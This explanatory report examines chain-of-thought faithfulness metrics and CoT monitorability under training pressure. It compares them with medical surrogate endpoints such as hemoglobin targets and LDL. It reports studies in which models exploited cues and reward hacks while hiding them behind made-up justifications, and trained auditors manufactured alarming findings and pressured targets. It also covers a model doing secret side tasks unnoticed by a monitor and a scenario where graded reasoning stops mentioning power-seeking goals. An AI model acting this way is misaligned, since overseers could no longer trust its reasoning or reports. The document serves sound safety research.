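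Training can also change what an admission means. Before training, a model may rarely mention the professor unless the professor's opinion affected its answer, but afterwards it may do so because training reinforced that kind of sentence. Schuff and colleagues give a similar example about explanations in general. If an explanation that accurately describes how one system reached its decision is attached to a second system that makes the same decision differently, it is just as convincing but no longer faithful.

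In this invented example, three models each answer 100 questions that contain a cue, and the cue changes 40 of each model's answers.

| | Before training | Learned to disclose | Learned a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the cue when it changed the answer (out of 40) | 10 | 38 | 38 |
| Mentions the cue when it didn't (out of 60) | 1 | 3 | 57 |
| Score on the cue test | 25% | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity | 98% | 95% | 5% |
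| Chance that the cue mattered, if the CoT mentions it | 91% | 93% | 40% |

The cue test can't distinguish the second model from the third because it includes only the 40 questions where the cue changed the answer. When the third model mentions the cue, a reader learns nothing about whether the cue changed the answer, because it did so in 40% of all cases and in 40% of the cases where the model mentioned it.

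If training never penalizes false admissions, a model could easily learn to mention every cue, because that is simpler than working out which ones mattered. Measuring specificity, the share of unaffected answers whose CoTs make no false admission, exposes this habit.

Specificity may only partly catch a subtler habit. Suppose a model admits to using the cue whenever its answer matches the one the cue suggested. Of the 60 unaffected answers, perhaps 12 match by coincidence. The model makes 12 false admissions, so its specificity is 48/60, or 80%, which looks respectable. But the model is wrong in all 12 cases where a reader would most need help. A developer should therefore report specificity separately for unaffected answers that match the cue.

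Tests with unfamiliar cues and tests of specificity work best together. A model that had learned to comment on anything odd in a prompt would admit to using many unfamiliar cues, so the developer needs to include some that don't affect the answer and check that the model doesn't claim they did.

### Admissions when training rewards only the answer

In 2025, Anthropic measured how often models admitted using a cue when they had no special training to do so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. For more worrying cues, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The CoTs that left out the cue were longer on average than those that admitted it, so the models weren't leaving it out just to be brief.

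Anthropic then tried to raise the rate indirectly. It trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard math and coding problems, rewarding only the results. The idea was that a model that relied more on its CoT would put more of its real reasoning there. The admission rate at first rose from its starting level by 63% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by 41% on the harder GPQA. But it leveled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, and much more training didn't raise it further.

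These gains are small, but they are easier to trust than gains from a reward for admissions. The training did not reward the model for mentioning cues, so it should not have taught the habit in the table, and the cue test was effectively a held-out measure.

In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a cue pointed to. The models learned to exploit the cue on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the test environments they disclosed this less than 2% of the time. They often wrote made-up justifications instead. In Anthropic's example, a cue points to fish as the answer to a question about what increases cancer risk, and the model argues at length for fish without mentioning the cue.

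This seems to conflict with the OpenAI experiment in the previous section, where a model without a penalty wrote more and more openly that it was going to cheat. The tasks probably explain the difference, since tampering with a codebase's tests takes some planning and copying an answer from the prompt doesn't. Anthropic notes that its questions were too easy to force the models to reason in writing.

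Even when a CoT mentions a hack, it may not explain much. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compares models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning with models whose prompts an optimizer rewrote to earn more reward. In all three test settings, the optimized prompts that led to frequent hacking described the hack more consistently than the trained models' CoTs did. The prompts explained it in detail, while the CoTs generally mentioned it only in passing.

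### Training a model to admit to cues

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained for admissions directly. Their method, *verbalization fine-tuning*, teaches the model to admit to cues before reinforcement learning gives it a reason to exploit them. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and about 3,350 MMLU questions, most of which contained one of two cues:

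- a black square beside the right answer in each worked example, and then beside a wrong answer in the real question;
- a wrong answer that the researchers had put in the model's mouth before asking it to reason.

They built the training data by comparing the model's answers with and without the cue. Where the cue had changed the answer and the CoT didn't admit it, they had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the reasoning the model gave without the cue so that it admitted to the cue's influence and ended with the cued answer. Where the cue had made no difference, they used the reasoning the model gave without the cue, unedited. The data therefore showed the model when to admit to a cue and when not to.

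Llama almost never admitted unprompted that a cue had influenced its answer, so Claude wrote nearly all the admissions in the training data. Llama was therefore learning to imitate Claude's account of Llama's reasoning. The test showed that the cue had changed Llama's answer, but Claude had no way to observe how.

The researchers then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers whenever a cue pointed to them. They did the same with an unprepared Llama and with one they had trained to ignore cues. The table gives averages for the five cues left out of the fine-tuning.

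| | Unprepared | Trained to ignore cues | Trained to admit to cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission rate before reinforcement learning | 8% | 4% | 43% |
| Admission rate afterward | 11% | 1% | 94% |
| Undetected hacks before, as a share of all answers | 9% | 2.5% | 6% |
| Undetected hacks afterward | 88% | 99% | 6% |

Training the model to ignore cues looked best before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, that model learned to exploit the cues anyway and hardly ever disclosed doing so. All three models ended up following the cue at least 99% of the time.

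The last column shows 6% both before and after reinforcement learning, even though the model's behavior became much worse. Before training, the model followed cues in roughly one answer in ten and admitted to a little under half of those cases. Afterward, it followed them nearly every time and admitted to nearly all of them. The share of all answers in which it followed a cue without admitting it therefore stayed the same.

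Admissions rose from 43% to 94% during reinforcement learning, even though the training didn't reward them. Turpin and colleagues think that fine-tuning had made it easier for the model to reach the hack by writing about the cue than by hiding it. If so, the admission helped to produce the answer, which is a good sign for faithfulness. But Turpin and colleagues warn that, on more complex tasks, writing about hacks could also lead a model to find some it would otherwise have missed.

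The result also doesn't show what would happen to admissions if training rewarded them. The researchers trained the model to disclose only once, using edited examples, and then trained it with a reward that ignored disclosure. A direct reward for admissions would have favored admitting to every cue.

### What happened to false admissions

Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model rarely made false admissions. Its specificity was 96% on the two training cues and 97% on the others, so it wasn't mentioning every cue. But it could still have been admitting to a cue whenever its answer matched it. The cues always pointed to wrong answers, and the model was right about 70% of the time without a cue, so few unaffected answers would have matched the cue by coincidence to reveal this.

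During reinforcement learning, Turpin and colleagues tracked *balanced accuracy*, the average of the admission rate and specificity. Guessing scores 50%. The fine-tuned model's score rose from 68% to 77%, then fell to 57% as the model began to admit to the cue almost every time. If its admission rate was about 94% by then, its specificity was only about 20%. By the end, the cue influenced every answer, so there were no unaffected cases left for measuring specificity.

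Turpin and colleagues point out that constant admission was technically correct in this setting, because the cue nearly always mattered. They suspect that training on a realistic mixture of hacking and honest work would not produce the habit. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't include such a mixture, and a developer would need the admissions to be reliable on that kind of data.

The admissions also became less informative. Before reinforcement learning, most of them named both the cued answer and the one the model's own analysis favored. Afterward, most were closer to "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C." This still alerts a reader to the cue, but the reader can't tell what the model would have answered without it. As with fluoride and bone, the researchers got more of what they were measuring, but its quality was lower.

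Some of the new language spread to questions without any cue, where the model wrote phrases like "I notice my data indicates" in its ordinary reasoning. It once wrote that it was biased toward an option it had considered early. Turpin and colleagues couldn't tell whether that claim was a hallucination or a true report of a bias that nobody had planted.

The evidence on unfamiliar cues is encouraging but limited. The rise from 8% to 43% came on cues that fine-tuning had never used. The later 94% is weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning had included all seven cues. When the researchers left three cues out of both stages, the admission rate on those three was 74% after reinforcement learning, and undetected hacks made up 15% of answers, compared with 63% for the unprepared model. However, all the cues were fairly similar, and the model that judged the CoTs was told which one to look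 for. Turpin and colleagues expect the method to work less well for strange or complicated hacks that a model is unlikely to describe.

A reward that penalized false admissions as well as missed ones would discourage the habit. Counterfactual simulation training is one attempt at this, since a false admission leads a reader to predict the wrong answer when the cue changes.

### When the monitor is also trained

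Developers also train models to look for misbehavior, and these models can learn to overstate what they find. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, as an auditor that holds a long conversation with another model, the target, and tries to uncover unwanted behavior.

They began with two rewards that scored each investigation on its own. Audits of ordinary production models were rated on how concerning the findings were, and audits of targets with a hidden behavior planted in their instructions received a yes-or-no reward. The auditor hacked both by learning to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. The auditor trained on the concern rating often pressured targets into confessing, and the one trained on the yes-or-no reward became aggressive and manipulative.

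The concern rating has the same flaw as a cue test without specificity. It rises with every alarming finding, and nothing lowers it when the target is harmless. Planting a hidden behavior in every target doesn't fix this, because an auditor that always reports a problem will then always be right that one exists.

Rosu and Wang replaced the separate scores with a *pairwise* reward, in which a judge compares two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. They also mixed in benign targets, which had no planted behavior. The pairwise reward was harder to hack, probably because the judge now saw an exaggerated report alongside another account of the same target. But the auditor still needed the benign targets to keep its false alarms low.

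Their best version used benign targets for half of its training. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms. It ran controlled experiments, varying one scenario after another to see how the target responded, rather than pushing for confessions.

The researchers also checked for improvements they hadn't trained for directly. The realism score of the auditor's conversations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus 4.6's score. The auditor's skills also carried over to a different set of auditing tools and to harder targets, whose hidden behavior came from fine-tuning instead of written instructions. Checking this transfer is like testing a model on unfamiliar cues, and the results make it less likely that the auditor had only learned to score well with its judge.

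## How much training pressure a metric can bear

Low doses of fluoride may have prevented some fractures even though high doses did not. Similarly, a faithfulness metric could track faithfulness under light training pressure but stop doing so under heavy pressure. Anemia from kidney disease is a useful comparison because researchers have tested the same kind of drug at several levels of the same surrogate.

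### Pushing hemoglobin toward normal

Healthy kidneys make erythropoietin, a hormone that causes bone marrow to produce red blood cells. Failing kidneys make too little of it, so patients have low levels of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Doctors treat them with manufactured versions of the hormone, such as epoetin and the longer-acting darbepoetin, which relieve symptoms and reduce the need for transfusions.

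Among people with kidney disease, those with anemia had more cardiovascular disease. According to *Erythropoietin Action in Stress Response, Tissue Maintenance and Metabolism*, this link led researchers to test whether patients would do better with higher hemoglobin. Three of the main trials compared a target near the normal range with a lower one:

| Trial | Patients | Hemoglobin target, g/dL (higher vs. lower) | Events (higher vs. lower) |
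|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Hematocrit (1998) | 1,233 on dialysis, with heart disease | About 14 vs. 10 | Deaths: 183 of 618 vs. 150 of 615 |
| CHOIR (2006) | 1,432 not on dialysis | 13.5 vs. 11.3 | Death, heart attack, stroke or hospital stay for heart failure: 125 of 715 vs. 97 of 717 |
| TREAT (2009) | 4,038 with diabetes, not on dialysis | 13 vs. placebo, with the drug given only below 9 | Death or cardiovascular event: 632 of 2,012 vs. 602 of 2,026. Stroke: 101 vs. 53 |

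The Normal Hematocrit trial compared targets of 42% and 30% for hematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells take up. The investigators stopped it early because a benefit had become very unlikely. CHOIR's investigators had hoped to show 25% fewer events with the higher target, according to *An Update on the Controversies in Anemia Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*. Instead, the risk was 34% higher (95% interval 3% to 74%).

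In TREAT, the overall risk of death or a cardiovascular event was about the same in both groups, but the risk of stroke nearly doubled. A fourth trial, CREATE, also found no cardiovascular benefit from a higher target. After these results, British guidelines lowered the target to 10–12 g/dL, as *Erythropoiesis-stimulating agent dosing, haemoglobin and ferritin levels in UK haemodialysis patients 2005–13* describes.

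Hemoglobin still predicted survival in the Normal Hematocrit trial. Within each group, patients with higher hematocrit died less often, even though more patients died in the group with the higher target. Healthier patients probably respond better to the drug, which would explain both facts. The earlier example of 100 CoTs followed the same pattern.

The higher target did improve quality of life in the Normal Hematocrit trial, according to the *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease*, although such gains tend to fade over time.

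### The target or the dose

Nobody has settled why the higher targets did harm. Reaching the target may itself be harmful, for example because extra red cells thicken the blood. Or the drugs may cause harm at the large doses needed to reach a high target. *Anemia in Chronic Kidney Disease* adds inflammation as a possible cause. Inflamed patients respond poorly to the drugs, so doctors give them more, and the inflammation also makes them more likely to die. A link between large doses and deaths therefore doesn't show that the doses caused the deaths.

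The trials can't separate these explanations because they randomized the target, which then determined the dose. CHOIR has a further problem because its two groups differed before treatment began. *Time-updated patterns of hemoglobin and hematocrit and the risk of CKD progression* reports that patients with the higher target were more likely to have a history of high blood pressure and bypass surgery, and had more severe heart failure.

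More recent evidence suggests that the harm starts somewhere above the usual target. *Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients* used British dialysis records to imitate an eight-month trial of three targets. Compared with a target of 9.5–11.5 g/dL, it found no sign of extra deaths at 10.5–12.5, but a possible increase at 12.5–14.5. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, and eight months may be too short to show slower harms.

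The British guideline applies its targets only to patients who take these drugs, not to those who take iron alone, so it treats the same hemoglobin level differently depending on how the patient reached it.

### Selecting hard on a noisy score

Strong pressure on a metric can also backfire without anything like a toxic drug. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the simplest version of the problem:

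M = G + error

M is the metric and G is the goal. For a CoT, M could be its score on a faithfulness metric and G how faithful it actually is. If a developer keeps only the CoTs with the highest scores, some will have scored well because they are faithful and others because the metric overrated them. How faithful the kept CoTs are overall depends on how common very large errors in the metric are.

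If G and the error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), selecting harder keeps helping. When G has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the error has an average of 0 and a variance of ε²,

average G among CoTs that score m = m / (1 + ε²)

With ε = 0.5, CoTs that score 2 have an average G of 1.6, and those that score 4 have an average of 3.2. The metric gets worse at ranking the CoTs that remain, because their scores are similar and much of the difference between them is error. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this decline is extremely slow.

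Errors with *heavy tails* are different. Very large errors are still rare, but much less so than under a normal distribution. In this invented example, half of a large set of CoTs are faithful (G = 1) and half are not (G = 0). The developer can use one of two metrics. Both have errors with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so both have the same correlation with faithfulness, 0.71. The first has normal errors. The second has heavy-tailed errors, which are equally likely to be positive or negative and follow this rule for any x above 0:

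P(error > x) = ½ × (1 + 2x)⁻³

| CoTs kept | Faithful, with normal errors | Faithful, with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% |
| Top 26% | 96% | 96% |
| Top 1.1% | 99.9% | 82% |
| Top 0.27% | More than 99.9% | 73% |
| Top 0.006% | More than 99.9% | 57% |

The two metrics look equally good when the developer keeps the top-scoring quarter of CoTs. As selection gets stricter, the metric with normal errors keeps improving, while the one with heavy-tailed errors gets steadily worse. To score above 3, a faithful CoT needs an error above 2 and an unfaithful one needs an error above 3. With normal errors, an error above 3 is about 32,000 times rarer than one above 2, so almost every CoT that scores above 3 is faithful. With heavy-tailed errors, it is only 2.7 times rarer, so many unfaithful CoTs also score above 3.

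If the developer selected even harder on the second metric, the faithful share would fall toward 50%, which is no better than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same rise and fall for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. They also offer a rough limit on how selective to be when errors have heavy tails:

smallest safe share to keep ≈ √(1/ρ² − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between M and G before selection. At a correlation of 0.9, the rule allows keeping as few as about half of the candidates, and at 0.99, about 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, which no faithfulness metric comes close to. The rule is very cautious for weaker metrics. At a correlation of 0.71 it rules out any selection, even though keeping the top quarter worked well in the example.

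Heavy tails in the goal have the opposite effect. If very good candidates are more common than very large errors, a high score usually means the candidate is good. This is unlikely to help with faithfulness, because a CoT can't be more than completely faithful.

Most faithfulness scores have a maximum, so their errors can't have heavy tails in the strict sense. For those metrics, the useful quantity is how many of the CoTs at or near the maximum got there because of a large error. A correlation over all CoTs is a poor measure of this because few score that high.

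### When unfaithful CoTs have the largest errors

So far the error has been independent of the goal, and selecting too hard has at worst wasted the developer's effort. If the error depends on the goal, selection can leave the developer worse off than choosing at random. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies two such cases.

In the first, G and the error are both normal but correlated with each other. If a is the variance of G, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, then for a high cutoff m,

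average G among CoTs that score above m ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The term a + c is also the covariance between G and M. So if the metric correlates positively with faithfulness before selection, harder selection keeps raising faithfulness. If the metric's errors are purely normal, a developer could therefore use an ordinary correlation check to predict whether harder selection will raise or lower faithfulness.

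In the second case, errors have heavy tails and tend to be larger when G is small. The highest scores then come mostly from the worst candidates, and the average G falls toward its minimum of zero in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where m is the cutoff and a larger k means lighter tails. Doubling the cutoff divides the average by 4 when k = 3 and by 8 when k = 4. Lighter tails therefore make the average fall faster, which is the reverse of what happens when errors are independent. So a developer needs to know both how large a metric's errors get and which CoTs have them.

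The metric's large errors could plausibly be concentrated in unfaithful CoTs, because a made-up account can include whatever the metric rewards and leave out real influences on the answer that score poorly, which an honest account has to include.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm, using a metric that underestimated how far a user's tastes drift toward what the algorithm has already shown them. The metric had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the version that scored best on the metric scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They present this as a suggestive toy example, not as evidence about real systems.

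Training differs somewhat from selecting from a fixed set, because a model can learn to write CoTs it would almost never have written before. But many mild training steps can still add up to very strong selection. Keeping the better half of a set ten times in a row leaves only 1 in 1,024. The total effect matters when a developer puts weak pressure on the CoT over a very long run, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done by accident.

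### Accidental grading at OpenAI

Because of results like Baker and colleagues', OpenAI's policy is not to grade the CoT when it trains reasoning models with reinforcement learning. In 2026 it disclosed that it had broken this policy by accident. It had used a new automated system to search its past training runs and found that some graders could see the CoT. These graders are language models that score a transcript of the model's work, and the score feeds into the reward. The problem affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the graders that could see the CoT scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

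OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, which published its own assessment. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes three kinds of evidence that the accident did little damage:

- OpenAI compared graders that could see the CoT with graders that couldn't. Access to the CoT had no easily measured effect on the rewards.
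- The models' scores on OpenAI's monitorability evaluations stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the score. It didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on the CoT to see how much it took to change particular properties, such as how confident the CoT sounds. The amounts it tried were not enough to change them. All but one of these experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the accident had affected in any released model.

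OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept the policy because it still expects that enough pressure on the CoT would reduce monitorability.

### Why a small effect on rewards can still matter

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis but pointed out that the comparison between graders wasn't very sensitive. Two graders that can't see the CoT might disagree about 3% of the time just because their prompts differ slightly. If so, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the CoT changed 1% of the scores.

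An effect of 1% would be unimportant in a small experiment. But leading developers train on so much data that even a tiny share of it can be large. Redwood Research supposes that the whole training run might have used ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). If graders saw the CoT in 1.5% of the run and it changed their scores 1% of the time, the affected part would be

10 trillion × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

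That could be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published study of how quickly training damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the true scale of the run but treats it as commercially sensitive.

Small pressures can also build up. Suppose each update to the model lowers the odds of a certain kind of admission by 0.1%. After 100 updates the odds are about 10% lower, which a developer might not notice. After 1,000 updates they are 63% lower, and after 5,000 they are more than 99% lower. In real training, the decline should slow as the admission becomes rarer, because there are fewer chances to penalize it.

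Redwood Research describes a scenario that would fit all of OpenAI's public evidence. Suppose graders see the CoT in 15,000 of every million trajectories. In 0.1% of those, the CoT mentions that the model wants power for itself, and the grader lowers the reward only in those cases. Graders would then penalize 15 trajectories per million. (The review says 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high.) Over the whole run, the model might learn to stop mentioning such goals without losing them. Its CoTs would otherwise be unchanged, so the monitorability score would stay constant.

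OpenAI's staff told Redwood Research that they consider this scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. They may have read enough trajectories to notice if 0.1% of them contained something so alarming, but a less striking admission would be easier to miss.

Even in this scenario, the CoT would probably still reveal attempts to do harm, so a monitor would keep much of its value for catching them. But researchers would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals. The problem could also spread to later models that learn from this model's outputs. Redwood Research estimated about a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed concerning statements of this kind.

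Overall, Redwood Research concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. That conclusion partly depends on trusting OpenAI. Redwood writes that the evidence would not convince someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

The third kind of evidence deserves the most weight because it directly tests how much training pressure a CoT can take. Redwood Research found it compelling for the properties OpenAI had studied. But training may change some properties much faster than others, and the published experiments didn't include rare admissions of bad goals.

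### Anthropic's larger exposure

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still avoided training on the CoT, but it failed to avoid this with its next models. An April 2026 Anthropic risk report disclosed that a technical error gave the reward code access to the CoT in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error was limited to office work, tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

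Anthropic doesn't know whether the training error changed how Mythos Preview reasons. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. However, Opus 4.6 had the same error, so the error alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

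The report mentions earlier models as another possible influence. Anthropic begins by training each model on transcripts from earlier ones, and some of the earliest had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Newer models could have inherited the habit of leaving such content out without anyone grading their chains of thought.

There had been at least two earlier incidents. Redwood Research describes an error that exposed the CoT in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's graders also saw its CoT, apparently because Anthropic's staff hadn't agreed on whether to avoid this.

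The larger error should have been easy to find. Inspecting the reward code's inputs in 100 random episodes would have had an over 99.9% chance of revealing at least one exposed CoT. The same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of revealing the error that affected less than 0.01% of samples. A better check for rare errors is to change only the CoT in many trajectories and see whether the reward changes.

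The problem has continued on a smaller scale. Webull reported that Anthropic estimated the exposure for its later models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at no less than 2.7% of episodes, and aims to bring it below 0.1%. A lower share is an improvement, but it doesn't by itself make the exposure safe, because a grader that ignores the CoT in 8% of episodes does less damage than one that penalizes every admission in 0.1% of them.

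### What a dose-response study would have to measure

To find out how much pressure a metric can bear, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models under different amounts of pressure and measure faithfulness or monitorability at each level. They would first need a sensible unit of pressure. Redwood Research suggests scoring the same trajectories with and without access to the CoT, then dividing the average difference in reward by the standard deviation of the reward. Taking the absolute value of each difference before averaging keeps increases and decreases from canceling out. Multiplying this ratio by the number of trajectories gives the total pressure.

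This total assumes that a weak effect over a long run does as much damage as a strong effect over a short one. Redwood Research makes the same assumption, but knows of no research that settles whether it is true or provides strong evidence against it. A direct test would compare an effect of 1% over ten million trajectories with an effect of 10% over one million. If the damage is the same, developers can use small experiments with stronger pressure to learn about very large runs. Otherwise, most existing experiments are a poor guide to accidents like OpenAI's.

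One group of models must get the same training without pressure on the CoT, because OpenAI found that other parts of training can also make models better at controlling what their CoTs contain.

An overall monitorability score isn't enough as an outcome measure. Suppose a model makes a particular revealing admission in 0.1% of its CoTs and training halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers would need to read about 47,000 CoTs from each model. They could read fewer by first training the models to make a harmless admission more often, then measuring how quickly the training pressure removes it. But a planted admission may disappear faster or slower than a natural one.

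Researchers would also need to choose carefully which CoTs to check for faithfulness. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, a random sample would have made the two metrics look equally good, because the difference appeared only among the highest scores. Researchers should therefore check mostly the highest-scoring CoTs and repeat the checks as training pressure increases.

The study could also avoid the problem that made the epoetin trials hard to interpret. Researchers could train several models to the same score on the metric, some under strong pressure and others under weak pressure, and then train some of them further, to a higher score. If the damage depends mainly on the score, a developer can limit it by stopping earlier. If it depends mainly on the strength of the pressure, a developer might reach the same score more safely with weaker pressure.

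## Testing a metric across many training runs, models and methods

A dose-response study would show how a metric behaves under more or less pressure, but only for one model and one kind of training. Developers will also want to use the metric on other models, including ones they haven't built yet. When a new drug arrives, doctors similarly have to judge whether a surrogate will behave as it did in earlier trials. Statisticians have developed methods for judging this from a whole collection of trials.

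### Why one trial can't validate a surrogate

Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points and the death rate by 2 percentage points. If the benefit is proportional to the fall in blood pressure, a new drug that lowers blood pressure by 5 points should lower the death rate by 1 percentage point. But the first drug may have saved lives in some way unrelated to blood pressure, or only large falls in blood pressure may help. The trial is consistent with all of these explanations because it gives only one pair of effects, and enrolling ten times as many patients would only measure that pair more precisely.

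Even if a developer judged a million CoTs from one training run, they would have only one pair of effects: the change in the metric and the change in faithfulness.

In 2000 Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues extended their earlier work to many trials at once, in *The Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Experiments*. They start with two equations for each trial i, where Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome:

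S = aᵢ + αᵢZ + error in S

T = bᵢ + βᵢZ + error in T

Here αᵢ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in that trial, and βᵢ is its effect on the true outcome. The errors are what the other terms leave unexplained for each patient.

The *individual-level association* is the correlation between the two errors. It shows whether a patient whose surrogate is better than expected also tends to have a better outcome than expected. The *trial-level association* compares the effects themselves, using a regression across trials:

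βᵢ = λ₀ + λ₁αᵢ + error

The *trial-level R²* is the share of the variation in βᵢ that this line explains. If it is 1, the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the true outcome perfectly. The intercept λ₀ should also be close to zero, because otherwise the line predicts that a treatment will change the outcome even if it has no effect on the surrogate.

A surrogate can be strongly associated with the real outcome at the individual level but only weakly at the trial level, or the reverse. For example, heart patients with extra heartbeats were more likely to die, but drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats more didn't save more lives. A developer deciding whether to train on a metric needs to know the trial-level association, but most published tests of faithfulness metrics measure something closer to the individual-level association.

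### The surrogate threshold effect

In this invented example, a developer does eight training runs and compares each resulting model with a control trained the same way but without the metric.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in pass rate (points) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Rise in faithfulness (points) | 1 | 6 | 4 | 11 | 9 | 17 | 14 | 18 |

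The best-fitting line is

rise in faithfulness = −0.5 + 0.47 × rise in pass rate

The R² is 0.87, and the intercept is close to zero. The developer trains a ninth model without measuring its faithfulness, and the pass rate rises by 10 points. The line predicts that faithfulness rose by about 4 points. But the earlier runs didn't lie exactly on the line, so the 95% prediction interval extends from a drop of 2.5 points to a rise of 11.

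In 2006, Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the prediction interval excludes a zero or harmful effect on the true outcome. In this example it is about 15 points, so if the pass rate rises by less than that, the developer can't be confident that faithfulness rose at all. The threshold is easier to act on than an R² because a developer can compare it directly with the rise in pass rate from a new run.

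Suppose the developer does measure faithfulness in the ninth run. This run was longer, and the model found a new way to satisfy the metric, so the pass rate rose by 45 points while faithfulness fell by 6. Including this run lowers R² from 0.87 to 0.04. There is no longer a threshold, because even a 100-point rise in the pass rate wouldn't rule out a fall in faithfulness. The results from the first eight runs were correct, but they covered only the range in which the metric worked.

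Trial-level estimates can also overstate how closely effects on S track effects on T. Both effects are usually estimated from the same patients, so their chance errors are correlated. If the treated group happens to contain healthier people, the drug will seem to improve both. Suppose none of a developer's training runs had any real effect, but S and T have a correlation of 0.7 across single CoTs. The estimated effects would have about the same correlation across runs, which gives an R² of about 0.49 from chance alone. Statisticians adjust for this in their models, but a developer could avoid it more simply by measuring the metric on half of the prompts and faithfulness on the other half.

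Eight runs are also too few. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which assesses medical treatments, counts a surrogate as reliable if the lower end of the confidence interval for its trial-level correlation is at least 0.85. The eight runs have a correlation of 0.93, but the confidence interval extends from 0.66 to 0.99. At the same correlation, the developer would need about 27 runs to meet this standard.

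### LDL cholesterol, a surrogate that held up across many treatments

LDL cholesterol has some of the strongest trial-level evidence in medicine. *Association Between Lowering LDL-C and Cardiovascular Risk Reduction Among Different Therapeutic Interventions* (Silverman, Ference and colleagues, 2016) pooled 49 trials with 312,175 patients. Each 1 mmol/L (about 39 mg/dL) fall in LDL was associated with 23% fewer major vascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, in trials of statins, and 25% fewer in trials of a group of other treatments.

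The similarity matters because the treatments lower LDL in different ways. Statins block the liver's production of cholesterol. The other group included diet, a drug that reduces cholesterol absorption from food, drugs that bind bile acids in the gut, and an operation that bypasses part of the intestine. If statins prevented heart attacks through some effect unrelated to LDL, it would be a strange coincidence for an intestinal operation to give nearly the same benefit per unit of LDL. The inherited variants that change LDL also suggest that the benefit comes from lowering LDL itself.

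Even so, LDL doesn't reliably predict the benefit of every drug that lowers it. Silverman and colleagues used the line from the established treatments to predict the effect of CETP blockers, which also raise HDL. The line predicted 10% fewer events, but patients had about 1% more. One CETP blocker, torcetrapib, had side effects that an LDL test can't detect. Another, anacetrapib, later reduced events roughly as its effect on LDL predicted. LDL is therefore a good surrogate for drugs that act mainly on LDL, but doctors still need long trials to find out whether a new drug has other effects.

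Evidence that a metric still tracks faithfulness under training would be convincing if several unrelated training methods all raised the score and produced about the same gain in faithfulness per point. Ten runs of one method would be much less convincing, since they could all share the same side effect.

### Tumor progression, a surrogate that depends on the cancer and the drug

Cancer trials often measure *progression-free survival*, the time until a patient's tumor grows by a set amount or the patient dies. Researchers can measure this sooner than overall survival. Overall survival is also harder to compare between treatments because patients often switch drugs once their tumors grow.

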